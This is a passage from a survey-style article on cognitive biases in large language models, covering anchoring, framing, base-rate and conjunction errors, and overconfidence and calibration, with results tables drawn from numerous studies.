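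On questions about beliefs, none of the four models committed the conjunction error or the gambler's fallacy in any run. Three always answered the base-rate question correctly. Claude 3 Opus never did, but it gave the typical human answer in only 10% of runs, so most of its errors were of another kind. The gains were uneven even across closely related questions. GPT-4 always answered two of three sample-size questions correctly but made the human error every time on the third.

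These results seem to contradict Chen and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4 but report both the conjunction error and the gambler's fallacy for ChatGPT. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Chen and colleagues asked for a ranking of eight statements about Linda, in which the relation between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" is easier to overlook than in a direct comparison. For the gambler's fallacy, they asked the model to generate 50 random coin tosses, whereas Bini and colleagues asked for a probability. A model can state that coin tosses are independent and still produce a sequence that switches between heads and tails too often.

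### Newer and larger models

Bini and colleagues then estimated how the chance of each kind of answer changed with generation and size, allowing for differences between families. The figures are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: newer instead of older model | −23 | +27 |
| Preferences: larger instead of smaller model | −33 | +22 (not significant) |
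| Beliefs: newer instead of older model | +41 | −33 |
| Beliefs: larger instead of smaller model | +24 | −16 |

Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On the six preference questions, Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

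The finding on beliefs is better supported because it matches Chen and colleagues' results and the results on trick puzzles. On preferences, larger models were clearly less rational, but the increase in human-like answers could be due to chance. There were only six questions, and the size comparison is uncertain for OpenAI's models because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 but list no parameter count for it. GPT-4o is also newer than GPT-4 and scores higher on a standard knowledge test.

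Knipper and colleagues found the opposite trend for risky choices. In their prospect theory tests, the share of biased answers fell from 59% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 37% for the largest, and o4-mini's was 19%. But the two studies define a rational answer differently. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 · 200 − 0.2 · 50 = 150 coins on average, so they count taking the sure 100 as bias. Bini and colleagues present a gamble in two wordings and count only taking the sure option both times as rational. A model that became more willing to gamble could therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the second, although taking the sure option throughout is consistent with expected utility theory in both tests.

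### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also used two tasks closer to financial work. Because these tasks required models to read charts, the team tested only GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller model from each of those families.

In the forecasting task, each model saw a chart of 40 past values of a random series and predicted later ones. The series followed

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

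where μ is a constant, here 0, εₜ is random noise, and ρ measures how much of one value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. A forecaster who acts as if ρ were 0.5 will predict 25, expecting a high value to last longer than it will. People make this error, most strongly when the true ρ is low. The researchers generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ and estimated from the forecasts which ρ each model seemed to assume.

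The three smaller models overestimated persistence as people do, while the large ones were close to the true value when forecasting the next step. But the large models made the same error as people when forecasting five steps ahead. They also made it for the next step after the researchers told them what kind of process generated the series. The same information had not changed people's forecasts in the original experiment.

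The other task showed models the 2017 price charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much of 1,000 units of money they would invest in each. In the original experiment, people invested more in stocks with high visual salience, an average of past daily returns that gives more weight to the days that catch the eye on the chart. Bini and colleagues report that larger models depended on salience more, as people do, but their regression coefficients support a weaker claim:

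| Family | Effect of visual salience, smaller model | Effect, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.0105 | −0.0016 |
| Claude | −0.0002 | +0.0171 |
| Gemini | −0.0301 | −0.0076 |

Each larger model's figure is the smaller model's coefficient plus the estimated effect of size. All three larger models shifted in the human direction, though the change for GPT was not significant. Only Claude 3 Opus showed the positive relation found in people. In the other two, the negative relation seen in the smaller models mostly disappeared.

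### Telling the model to be rational

Bini and colleagues tested whether instructions could correct the errors. Asking the model, in one sentence, to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second increase is only weakly significant. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs.

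Longer instructions did no better than the single sentence. On three questions about risky choices, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no significant difference. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the errors it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information makes the models answer less well. Describing the human errors may also have made the models more likely to repeat them.

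The researchers conjecture that fine-tuning on human ratings may teach advanced models human preferences, including inconsistent ones, and that more training data and computing power may help large models answer probability questions correctly. The experiments can't test either explanation because they compare finished models that differ in many ways at once.

They also can't show how the models of 2026 behave. Kraishan's experiment with seven newer models is only weak evidence, because it used five items per bias. To find out directly, researchers would have to put the same sixteen questions to current models, along with new versions that could not have been in their training data.

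### The evidence by type of error

| Error | What people do | What models do | How consistent the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction error | Judge a combination likelier than one of its parts | GPT-3 and ChatGPT made it; four large models of 2023 and 2024 avoided it | Mixed, perhaps because of the wording |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignore how common something is to begin with | Most avoided it, even GPT-3; Claude 3 Opus usually made a different error | Fairly consistent, but mainly on well-known problems |
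| Intuitive errors in trick puzzles | Err in 55% of cases | 80% for a late GPT-3, 0% for ChatGPT with GPT-4 | Clear trend, but only in OpenAI's models |
| Sample-size neglect | Expect small samples to be as regular as large ones | GPT-3 made it; GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each made it on one of three questions | Mixed, even within one model |
| Gambler's fallacy | Expect tails after a run of heads | Large models gave correct probabilities; ChatGPT erred when generating tosses | Mixed, with different tasks |
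| Ambiguity aversion | Prefer known odds to unknown ones | ChatGPT and all four large models showed it | Consistent, but only in models up to 2024 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Become impatient when a reward is immediate | Three of four large models showed it | One study, one question |
| Excessive caution about losses | Refuse gambles that are favourable on average | Varies by model; larger models were less cautious in one survey | Conflicting, with a disputed norm |
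| Overestimated persistence | Expect high or low values to last too long | Smaller models did this; large ones did so mainly in longer forecasts | One study |
| Stereotyped guesses | Judge by fit with a stereotype | 53% of answers across 45 models | One survey, with a weak norm |

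## How strongly do anchors and framing move a model's answers?

Some models' answers shift almost one for one with an irrelevant number, while others barely change. The size of the shift depends heavily on the model's confidence in its own answer. The evidence on framing is more limited. Most studies find that rewording shifts models' answers in the same direction as people's, but one finds the opposite.

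### The anchoring index

Anchoring studies usually ask for the same estimate twice, once after a high anchor and once after a low one. The anchoring index relates the difference between the estimates to the difference between the anchors:

A = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 900 and 100 and the median estimates are 500 and 300, respectively. Then the index is A = (500 − 300) / (900 − 100) = 0.25, so the gap between the estimates is a quarter of the gap between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. A negative index means the higher anchor produced the lower median estimate.

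*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index is around 0.4 to 0.6 in experiments with people. But the index depends on the choice of anchors. If the estimates of 500 and 300 had followed anchors of 9,900 and 100, the index would be 0.02, so a low index may reflect absurd anchors rather than a model's resistance to anchoring.

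Malberg and colleagues' average anchoring score of 0.39 can't be compared with this human range, because they calculated it from answers with and without an anchor.

### A hundred questions about fjords and pelicans

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions from examples written by people, who then selected the usable drafts and looked up the answers.

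Sixty questions have two steps. The model first says whether, for example, Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number. The other 40 questions begin with an irrelevant statement, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then ask for an estimate, such as the weight of a pelican. The researchers asked each model each version 100 times, or 30 times for one expensive model.

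They count a two-step question as anchored if the high and low anchors produce significantly different estimates and the index is above 0.4. A slot-machine question counts if the irrelevant number changes the estimates significantly and by more than 20% on average. Seven of the 11 models show the range of results:

| Model | Anchoring index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
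|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Larger models and reasoning models showed less anchoring. Huang and colleagues conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people. Six of the 11 models fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o and both reasoning models fall below the human range. That range comes from experiments that used different questions, so the comparison is inexact.

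The larger models' advantage may come partly from steadier answers. Both measures of the size of the shift ignore its direction, so they count random variation as bias. The significance tests remove some of this noise, but they also ignore direction. A small model that answers erratically can therefore look more anchored than it is.

### Why the studies disagree

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2026) seems to contradict these results. According to Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the anchor.

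The two findings are mostly compatible. GPT-4o was less anchored than smaller models on SynAnchors, but it was still anchored on 27% of the questions. Simple instructions also failed on SynAnchors. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to think carefully, the share of anchored questions went from 35% to 37%, and when they supplied background knowledge, it rose to 51%. A prompt that made the model set a standard for its answer before giving one lowered the share to 25%. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's share went from 40% to about 41%.

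Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step is also different from using a model trained to reason. The simulated price negotiations in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggest, as SynAnchors does, that models trained to reason are less influenced by anchors.

The anchors differed too. Lou and Sun's were facts and expert opinions, which can be worth following. A slot machine's result never is.

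Differences in knowledge complicate comparisons between small and large models. In one example from Knipper and colleagues, a model is told about 130,000 travellers on Florida's interstates and then asked for the state's population, which is over 20 million. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased. A model that has memorized the population will pass, but it may be just as easy to anchor as other models on a question it can't answer.

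Huang and colleagues tried to choose questions that models could not already answer, which gets harder with each new generation. Jhang reused some of their questions, added new ones and first checked which the models could already answer. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at both its low and high reasoning settings, failed this check, so Jhang excluded their results from formal tests of anchoring. Jhang also rejected 24 of the 60 two-step questions in SynAnchors, 19 of them because they had no factual answer.

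*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5 on a single pricing task. Each of the other models gave the same price whatever the anchor. The paper concludes that anchoring is a trait of particular models. But a model that returns the same price every time may have a strong default for that product, and one scenario can't show how it would respond to anchors in others.

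Two studies looked for the source of anchoring inside the models. Huang and colleagues disturbed the internal values of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed ten anchored questions, then restored them one place at a time to see which ones brought the original answer back. The values for the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the early layers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that connections between components explain the effect better than single components do, and that the relevant connections vary with model family and fine-tuning. A fix that works in one model may therefore fail in another.

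### When is it right to follow a number?

Moving an estimate towards a number is an error only if the number carries no information about the answer. Someone who has no idea how many fjords Norway has, and reads in an atlas that it has 2,500, should move their estimate towards 2,500.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move in a simple case. Suppose a model's own estimate is *m*, with a typical error of σₘ, and a source gives the number *a*, with an independent typical error of σₐ. If both errors follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

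(1 − w) · m + w · a, where w = σₘ² / (σₘ² + σₐ²)

If the experimenter replaces a high *a* with a low one, the estimate changes by *w* times the difference between them. The anchoring index of a perfectly rational model is therefore *w*. When the model and the source are equally reliable, *w* is 0.5, which is in the middle of the human range. If the model's typical error is a third of the source's, *w* falls to 0.1. A number from a random generator carries no information about the answer, which corresponds to an infinite σₐ, so *w* is 0.

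An index of 0.5 can thus be ideal or a serious error, depending on where the anchor came from. The formula also predicts that an uncertain model will follow an informative number further than a confident model would. Yang (2026) notes in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* that Owusu and Feldman (2026) connect anchoring with the model's confidence and with its training after pretraining. A link with confidence would be rational for informative numbers but still a bias for random ones, because they carry no information about the answer, however unsure the model is.

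The question about fjords doesn't say where the 2,500 came from, so a model may reasonably take it as a hint, like the 87% in the budget question. AnchorBench (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and varying how the number enters the prompt.

### The same number from two sources

To separate bias from the sensible use of information, a test has to ask the same question with the same number, attributed once to a slot machine and once to an expert. Otherwise, differences in the model's answers might come from the size of the numbers or from the questions. The prompt also has to state plainly that the slot machine's number is random. The model must not already know the answer, since it could then rightly ignore both sources. An estimate made without any anchor provides the baseline.

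Jhang's experiment has most of these features. For each of 50 questions, the true answer is multiplied by 1.5 to get the high anchor and divided by 1.5 to get the low one. If the true answer is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. One version attributes the anchor to an unrelated random generator, and another to a reliable reference source.

The index uses logarithms, so that 20 and 30 are as far apart as 2,000 and 3,000:

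A = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

With anchors of 900 and 400, estimates of 630 and 570 give an index of about 0.12. Jhang calculates the index separately for each source and subtracts the index for random numbers from the index for reliable ones. The difference shows whether the model distinguishes between the sources. Both indices still have to be reported, because a model with indices of 0.9 for reliable numbers and 0.5 for random ones has the same difference as a model with 0.4 and 0, but only the second model ignores random numbers.

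The effect of random numbers varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, had an index of about 0.95, so its answers followed the random numbers almost completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, had an index of 0.04. The averages for gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. Jhang ran a formal test only on Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and could not confirm that random numbers anchored either model. This doesn't prove that they are immune, and the results don't cover extreme anchors, because all the anchors were fairly close to the truth.

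The answer format also changed the result. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3 8B and rose to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. A study that used only the five-estimate format would have found a much smaller gap between the two models.

Another of Jhang's experiments suggests that newer models can distinguish useful cues from useless ones in everyday decisions too. The prompt labelled one of two options as the existing arrangement or the default, with a note that the label was assigned at random. Several of the label's effects were small, but advice from an independent adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances moved every model's estimates by more than five percentage points.

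Yang found that when GPT and Claude models looked for errors in a text, they largely adopted an error count stated in the prompt, while Gemini models hardly did. However, the design doesn't separate anchoring from following instructions. In Jhang's test, the model isn't asked to adopt the number, so following instructions is a less likely explanation.

### Framing in people and in models

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment, from 1981, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between the certain death of 400 people and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These are the same two programmes, but only 22% took the certain option, 50 percentage points fewer than in the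 first group.

Results for models come from several kinds of test:

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | One gamble worded as a gain and as a loss, four models of 2023 and 2024 | Three models switched as people do in every run; one always took the sure option |
| Malberg and colleagues | Generated business decisions, 20 models of 2024 | Human direction in every model, mean score 0.41 |
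| Knipper and colleagues | Options described by success or by failure, 45 models up to 2025 | Answer favoured by the framing in 47% of cases |
| Kraishan | Five items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, seven newer models | Opposite direction, mean score −0.34 |

The average from Knipper and colleagues is close to what random choice between two options would give, but the models differ widely. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer in 74% of cases and its larger successor Phi-4 in 18%. One example compares a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one whose patients die in 11% of cases. Converting both figures to survival rates shows that the second surgeon is better, with 89% of patients surviving. The disease problem has no right answer of this kind, so the only error is switching answers when the framing changes.

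A model can therefore do well on the surgeon problem and still switch its answer on the disease problem. The gap between Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4 may reflect better arithmetic as much as greater resistance to wording.

The same difficulty affects a test by Jhang in which two groups make up 60% and 40% of a population. The prompt gives either the success rate or the failure rate of each group, and always asks for the overall chance of success. If the success rates are 50% and 40%, the answer is 0.6 · 50 + 0.4 · 40 = 46%. The other wording gives failure rates of 50% and 60%, so the overall chance of failure is 54%, which must be subtracted from 100% to get the same 46%. A model that omits this subtraction will answer 54%. The eight-point difference between wordings then comes from a calculation error rather than an attraction to positive words.

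Jhang's figures imply an average gap of about nine points between the wordings when models answered directly. The gap was close to zero when the prompt made them work through the calculation in short steps. That fits an arithmetic error better than a lasting preference for one wording. But Jhang measures only the size of the gap, so the result can't show whether models shifted in the same direction as people do. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good answer, since a model that answers 60% under both wordings is wrong both times.

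### What could reverse a framing effect?

Kraishan's negative score is the only one in the table that suggests a reversal, and it may come from a mismatch in the order of subtraction. If the sign is right, the newer models reacted to wording in the opposite way from people, which has three possible explanations.

Recognition of the famous task is the weakest of these explanations. A model that has memorised the disease problem will score 0 if it repeats a consistent answer and above 0 if it repeats what most people chose, but it won't score below 0. Kraishan's items were also business decisions, not the classic problem. Recognition better explains the perfect human pattern in Bini and colleagues' study, which used Kahneman and Tversky's original gamble.

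Overcorrection is more plausible. A model trained to be careful with loaded wording might discount a positive description too heavily and so prefer the option described negatively. If training causes this, a pretrained model should show the human effect or none, and its fine-tuned version should show the reverse on the same items. Kraishan's comparison can't test this because it covers only finished models.

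Jhang found something similar with hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The prompt revealed an outcome, told the model to set it aside and asked how likely it had seemed beforehand. Knowing the outcome usually raises people's estimates, but it lowered those of gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the high setting, Gemini's estimates fell by about four percentage points.

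When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for Gemini at the high setting. The instruction therefore caused part of the downward shift, at least in Sonnet 5.5, which shows that a model can overshoot when told to disregard something. That effect came from a sentence in the prompt, not from training, and Jhang does not settle what caused the overall decline.

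Item format is the best-supported explanation, because it has changed the size of framing effects in controlled comparisons. In Jhang's test with the two groups, just asking for a weight next to each of several estimates widened the gap between the wordings by 3.9 points. These results don't show that format can reverse the direction of a framing effect, but Kraishan's procedure differed from that of Malberg and colleagues in more than the choice of models.

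Testing some of the 2024 models with Kraishan's procedure would distinguish between these possibilities. If they also scored below zero on the five items, the items or the scoring would be responsible. If they scored above zero, as they did in the original study, the reversal in the newer models would be real, and comparing the newer models' pretrained and fine-tuned versions could test for overcorrection.

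## Do models overestimate how likely they are to be right?

Most models overestimate how likely they are to be right, usually by the most on hard questions. Some 2026 models have confidence that nearly matches their accuracy on some tasks, while others state near certainty but get one answer in six wrong.

### Measuring overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence is a model's mean stated confidence minus its accuracy. A model whose stated confidence averages 90% but who gets 75% of its answers right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A negative result means the model is underconfident. Calibration is how closely accuracy matches stated confidence at each confidence level.

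A model can be right on average and still badly calibrated. Suppose it gives ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

If a model answers ten questions with a mean confidence of 70% and gets seven right, its overconfidence is zero. But if the five answers it is less confident in are more accurate than the other five, anyone who trusts the confident answers and checks only the rest will miss most of the errors.

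Expected calibration error (ECE) detects this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The example gives 0.5 · |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 · |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.3. The result depends on how the answers are binned, since a single bin holding all ten would give an ECE of 0.

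For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. Researchers can also read the probability the model assigns to its answer, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, though developers of commercial models often withhold these probabilities. A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of replies that agree, so 14 matching replies out of 20 would mean 70% confidence.

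Stated confidence and internal probabilities can give different results. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small fine-tuned models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, and their internal probabilities separate right from wrong answers much better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated in the three models where the two could be compared. The models in that study wrote out their reasoning before answering, which distorts the probabilities. Once the text contains "the answer should be C", the letter C is very likely to follow even if the reasoning is wrong.

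Agreement among samples fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### Models and people on the same questions

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 10,000 yes–no questions that they were unlikely to have seen in training. A program combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, using logical rules. For example, if one place lies in a second and the second lies in a third, then the first lies in the third. GPT-4o turned the results into questions beginning "Is it true that". The five models answered the questions and stated the probability that each answer was right.

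The researchers also checked 2,000 of the questions by hand for ambiguity and gave people ten each. The human figures come from 545 participants. On these 2,000 questions the results were:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 |
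| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o and the Llama models but far less overconfident. The comparison is not quite fair, because people earned more for reporting their confidence honestly.

GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, so its errors were systematic, and asking it the same questions again would not have exposed them. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time, although the researchers had set both models to give the least random replies.

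The models' excess confidence also grew as they became less sure. Sun and colleagues fitted a line to accuracy at each level of confidence. Its slope would be 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, but it was 2.57 for GPT-4o and 2.77 for o1. For people it was about 0.5. The lines imply these accuracies:

| | Accuracy at 100% confidence | Accuracy at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 54% |
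| o1 | 86% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 68% |
| People | 81% | 76% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 20 percentage points when it said it was certain and by 36 points when it said it was 90% sure. People were overconfident by 19 and 14 points at the same levels. When people thought they were only guessing, they were right 54% of the time, which made them slightly underconfident.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know least are worst at judging how little they know. But the steep slope also means that a small drop in confidence signals a large drop in accuracy. Users can therefore make good use of GPT-4o's stated confidence, but only if they have learned that "90%" means little better than a 50% chance of being right.

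### When people see the model's answer

In a second experiment, 1,161 people answered ten of these questions and could then revise their answers. One group received no help. A second saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw both the answer and the model's confidence in it.

| Group | Accuracy before → after | Confidence before → after | Overconfidence before → after (points) |
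|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate, but it raised their confidence by more, so their overconfidence more than doubled. Also showing them the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further, but it clearly made them more overconfident.

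Almost all of the change came from people who had been unsure. Those with above-median confidence hardly changed. The model's own confidence also mattered. Answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence did not improve people's accuracy, but they raised overconfidence by 13 points, or 16 when people saw the model's stated confidence. People evidently did not take 80% confidence as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

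More accurate answers can still lead to worse decisions if someone stakes money on them. Sun and colleagues show with a formal model that excess confidence can lead to overinvestment, which can lose more money than the extra accuracy earns.

### Holding on to an answer, or giving it up

A model's confidence also affects whether it changes its answer when someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and University College London, tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* using two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and measured its confidence using its internal probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy.

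After Gemma's first answer, a second prompt included advice from a fictitious model. The advice agreed with the answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Researchers couldn't run this experiment on people, because people can't forget an answer on request.

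Gemma changed its first answer in 13% of cases when the answer was visible and in 33% when it was hidden. With contrary advice, it changed a visible answer in 39% of cases and a hidden one in 85%. Displaying the answer without any advice raised Gemma's confidence in it to 21 points above the level that Bayes' rule supports. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers displayed a wrong answer to a trivially easy question as Gemma's own, the model corrected it in about three quarters of cases.

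Bayes' rule also gives the right response to contrary advice. If Gemma's confidence in its answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* chooses the other option, the new confidence should be

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With *p* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.7 this is 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63, so Gemma should keep its answer. In general it should switch only if *p* is below *a*. With its first answer hidden, it switched far too readily:

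| Adviser's accuracy | Switch if confidence is below | Gemma mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, so the top row resembles anchoring on a random number. Overall, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule says it should have, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed both tendencies. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its visible answers, but its probabilities were not available for that comparison.

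Turner reports in *AI Models Can Forget, Doubt, and Overreact, Google Study Finds* that the researchers speculate that training on human feedback encourages this deference. Two systems built on the same model may respond differently to the same objection if only one of them shows the model the earlier answer.

### Has the gap narrowed?

How much models overestimate their accuracy on average depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They also asked models to guess the age at which a person would die and to give the probability that the guess was within a given number of years, then checked these probabilities against US life tables. The models' stated probability was 34% for a margin of one year, compared with a true figure of 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, compared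 with 92%. People also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. This hard–easy effect arises because confidence changes less than accuracy as a task gets harder. Xu, Wen and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three older models was even less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

On the life-expectancy task, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 for reasoning models and 0.15 for other models. The strongest models also did well on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to a human tester's 0.105, though one person is a weak baseline. Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing with a constant 25% confidence. The worst score, 0.367, came from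 a recent model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Results for newer models vary just as widely:

| Model | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming the author of a text | 15% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming the author of a text | 14% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Naming the author of a text | 22% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming the author of a text | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Question answering by agents | 98.5% | 83% |
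| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open mathematical conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The authorship figures come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026). They show that a model can be inaccurate without being highly overconfident, since three of the four models mostly indicated that they did not know. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) and cover only answers given with at least 90% confidence, which were almost all of its answers.

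The last row comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates implied about 54 successes among the 87 valid problems, but it succeeded on nine. This selection probably exaggerates how much the model overestimates itself in general, because picking the problems with the highest estimates also picks the ones with the largest overestimates.

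Scale AI calculates a calibration error from the confidence models state in their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In its February 2026 results, listed in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the error was 46% to 50% for the three most accurate models and at least 67% for the rest. Mistakes in the answer key may inflate these numbers, since an independent review suggested that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

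The gap has therefore nearly closed for some leading models on some tasks, but it remains large on the hardest ones. These studies use different questions, so they can't show how fast the gap is changing. Running Sun and colleagues' 2,000 questions on current models would compare them directly with the older models and people.

### Does fine-tuning widen it?

Models usually overestimate how likely they are to be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on a standard multiple-choice test, using the models' internal probabilities as the measure of confidence. Fine-tuning, together with the chat format, raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy,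 by about 16 points. The increase in ECE ranged from 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B (0.06 to 0.11) to 36 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model (0.06 to 0.42). *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar rise on factual questions, from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral's Nemo 12B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the fine-tuned models an answer either as their own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own, which resembles Gemma's tendency to stick with answers it could see. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is an easy way to get a more realistic confidence estimate.

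Fine-tuning can worsen or improve calibration, depending on the type. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training that rewarded only correct answers made Qwen3 8B more overconfident. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further training on example answers, including examples of self-evaluation, reduced a smaller Qwen3 model's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034. Turning a pretrained model into an assistant therefore doesn't have to leave it poorly calibrated.

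### When to act, ask or refer

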